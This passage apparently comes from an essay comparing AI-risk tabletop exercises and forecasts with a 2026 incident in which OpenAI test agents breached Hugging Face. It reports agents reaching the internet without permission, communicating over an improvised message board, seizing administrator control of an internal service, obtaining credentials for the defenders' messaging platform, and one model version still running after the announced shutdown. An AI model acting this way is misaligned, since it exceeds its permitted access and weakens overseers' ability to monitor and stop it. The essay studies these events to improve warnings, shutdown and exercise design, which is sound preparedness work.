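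The incident tested targeted shutdown only in an easy setting, because OpenAI owned the computers. Even so, the shutdown took days. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert on July 19 and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23. It then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A government that wanted to shut down agents on thousands of companies' machines would first need to know where the agents were.

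Only one of the four groups asked for communications that agents could not compromise, but that request now seems more important than its place on the list suggests. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's account does not mention agents reading the defenders' messages, but a company can't safely plan its response on a platform that the agents have credentials for.

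The intrusion didn't test backup systems for food and finance, a back channel to China, or weapons against rogue agents. A grader should mark these measures as untested rather than unnecessary, because one limited incident can't show that later ones won't require them.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

RAND's list of capabilities and playbooks contains no requirement for AI companies to report dangerous behaviour during testing. The players acted as government officials and encountered the agents only after an attack, so they had little reason to think about alerts inside a developer. The Hugging Face incident suggests this was an important omission.

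A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to agents in the same series of tests, but those on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. They resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

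According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response did not recognise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. As with Crimson Contagion, some people had found a problem and the organisation did not fix it in time, although here this was partly because the information did not reach the right people.

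Hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were. Judging the June 27 decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also searched its old training records with monitoring methods it had improved after the attack, so those findings don't show what staff could have noticed in June. The July 5 discovery is harder to excuse, because agents in control of an internal service were a serious problem regardless of what happened next.

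An organiser could turn this sequence into an exercise for AI companies. Players would receive the May, June and July alerts mixed with a realistic number of false alarms, and would have to decide when to stop the tests. The exercise would start weeks before the point where Robot Insurgency begins.

### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*. It estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put the figure closer to 75%.

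At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that the forecast placed a year ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so if the same ratio held throughout, events that it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029 at the slower pace or late 2028 at the faster one. But the ratio may not hold, because the forecast assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If that feedback is delayed, later events could slip further, and if it is stronger than assumed, events could catch up with the forecast.

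Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant by each one, which helps when the wording is vague. They also have a stake in the result, and an overall percentage leaves room for judgement even when the grader is honest. Suppose five measures moved at 30%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 120% of the predicted pace. Their average is 70% and their median is 60%. If a grader dropped the slowest measure as unrepresentative, the average would rise to 80%. An independent grader could reduce the room for judgement by publishing every prediction with its mark and weight.

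The percentage also measures only the pace of technical progress, not whether the forecast was right about what governments, companies and AI systems would do. To grade what the project's exercises contributed, someone would need to list the decisions the forecast predicted, such as when a government starts to intervene in an AI company, and compare each with what happened.

### Learning from a single event

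One incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it will happen. A period without incidents is also weak evidence against a rare event. Suppose an official thinks the annual chance of a Robot Insurgency is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After a year without one, the official should lower the probability of the 10% figure only from 50% to about 48%. An exercise that set the attack in that year got the timing wrong, but the official has learned little about whether one will happen later.

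Comparing an exercise's requirements with real events can show that people needed something and didn't have it. An organiser can then replay the event to estimate whether having it would have helped. Curry describes how a Royal Navy team replayed events in this way from 1942 to 1945. The team reconstructed recent U-boat attacks from escort ships' reports, worked out a better tactic and taught it to the ships' commanders. It then revised the tactic based on their experience at sea.

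The organiser of an AI exercise could replay July 16 to 20, 2026 in the same way. Some groups would play the two companies as they were, and others would play them with an agreement to share evidence after any AI-driven intrusion. If the groups with the agreement usually found the match by July 17, the agreement would be worth trying. The organiser would have to change the names and recruit people who hadn't followed the news, because players who knew the real story would look for OpenAI's server from the start.
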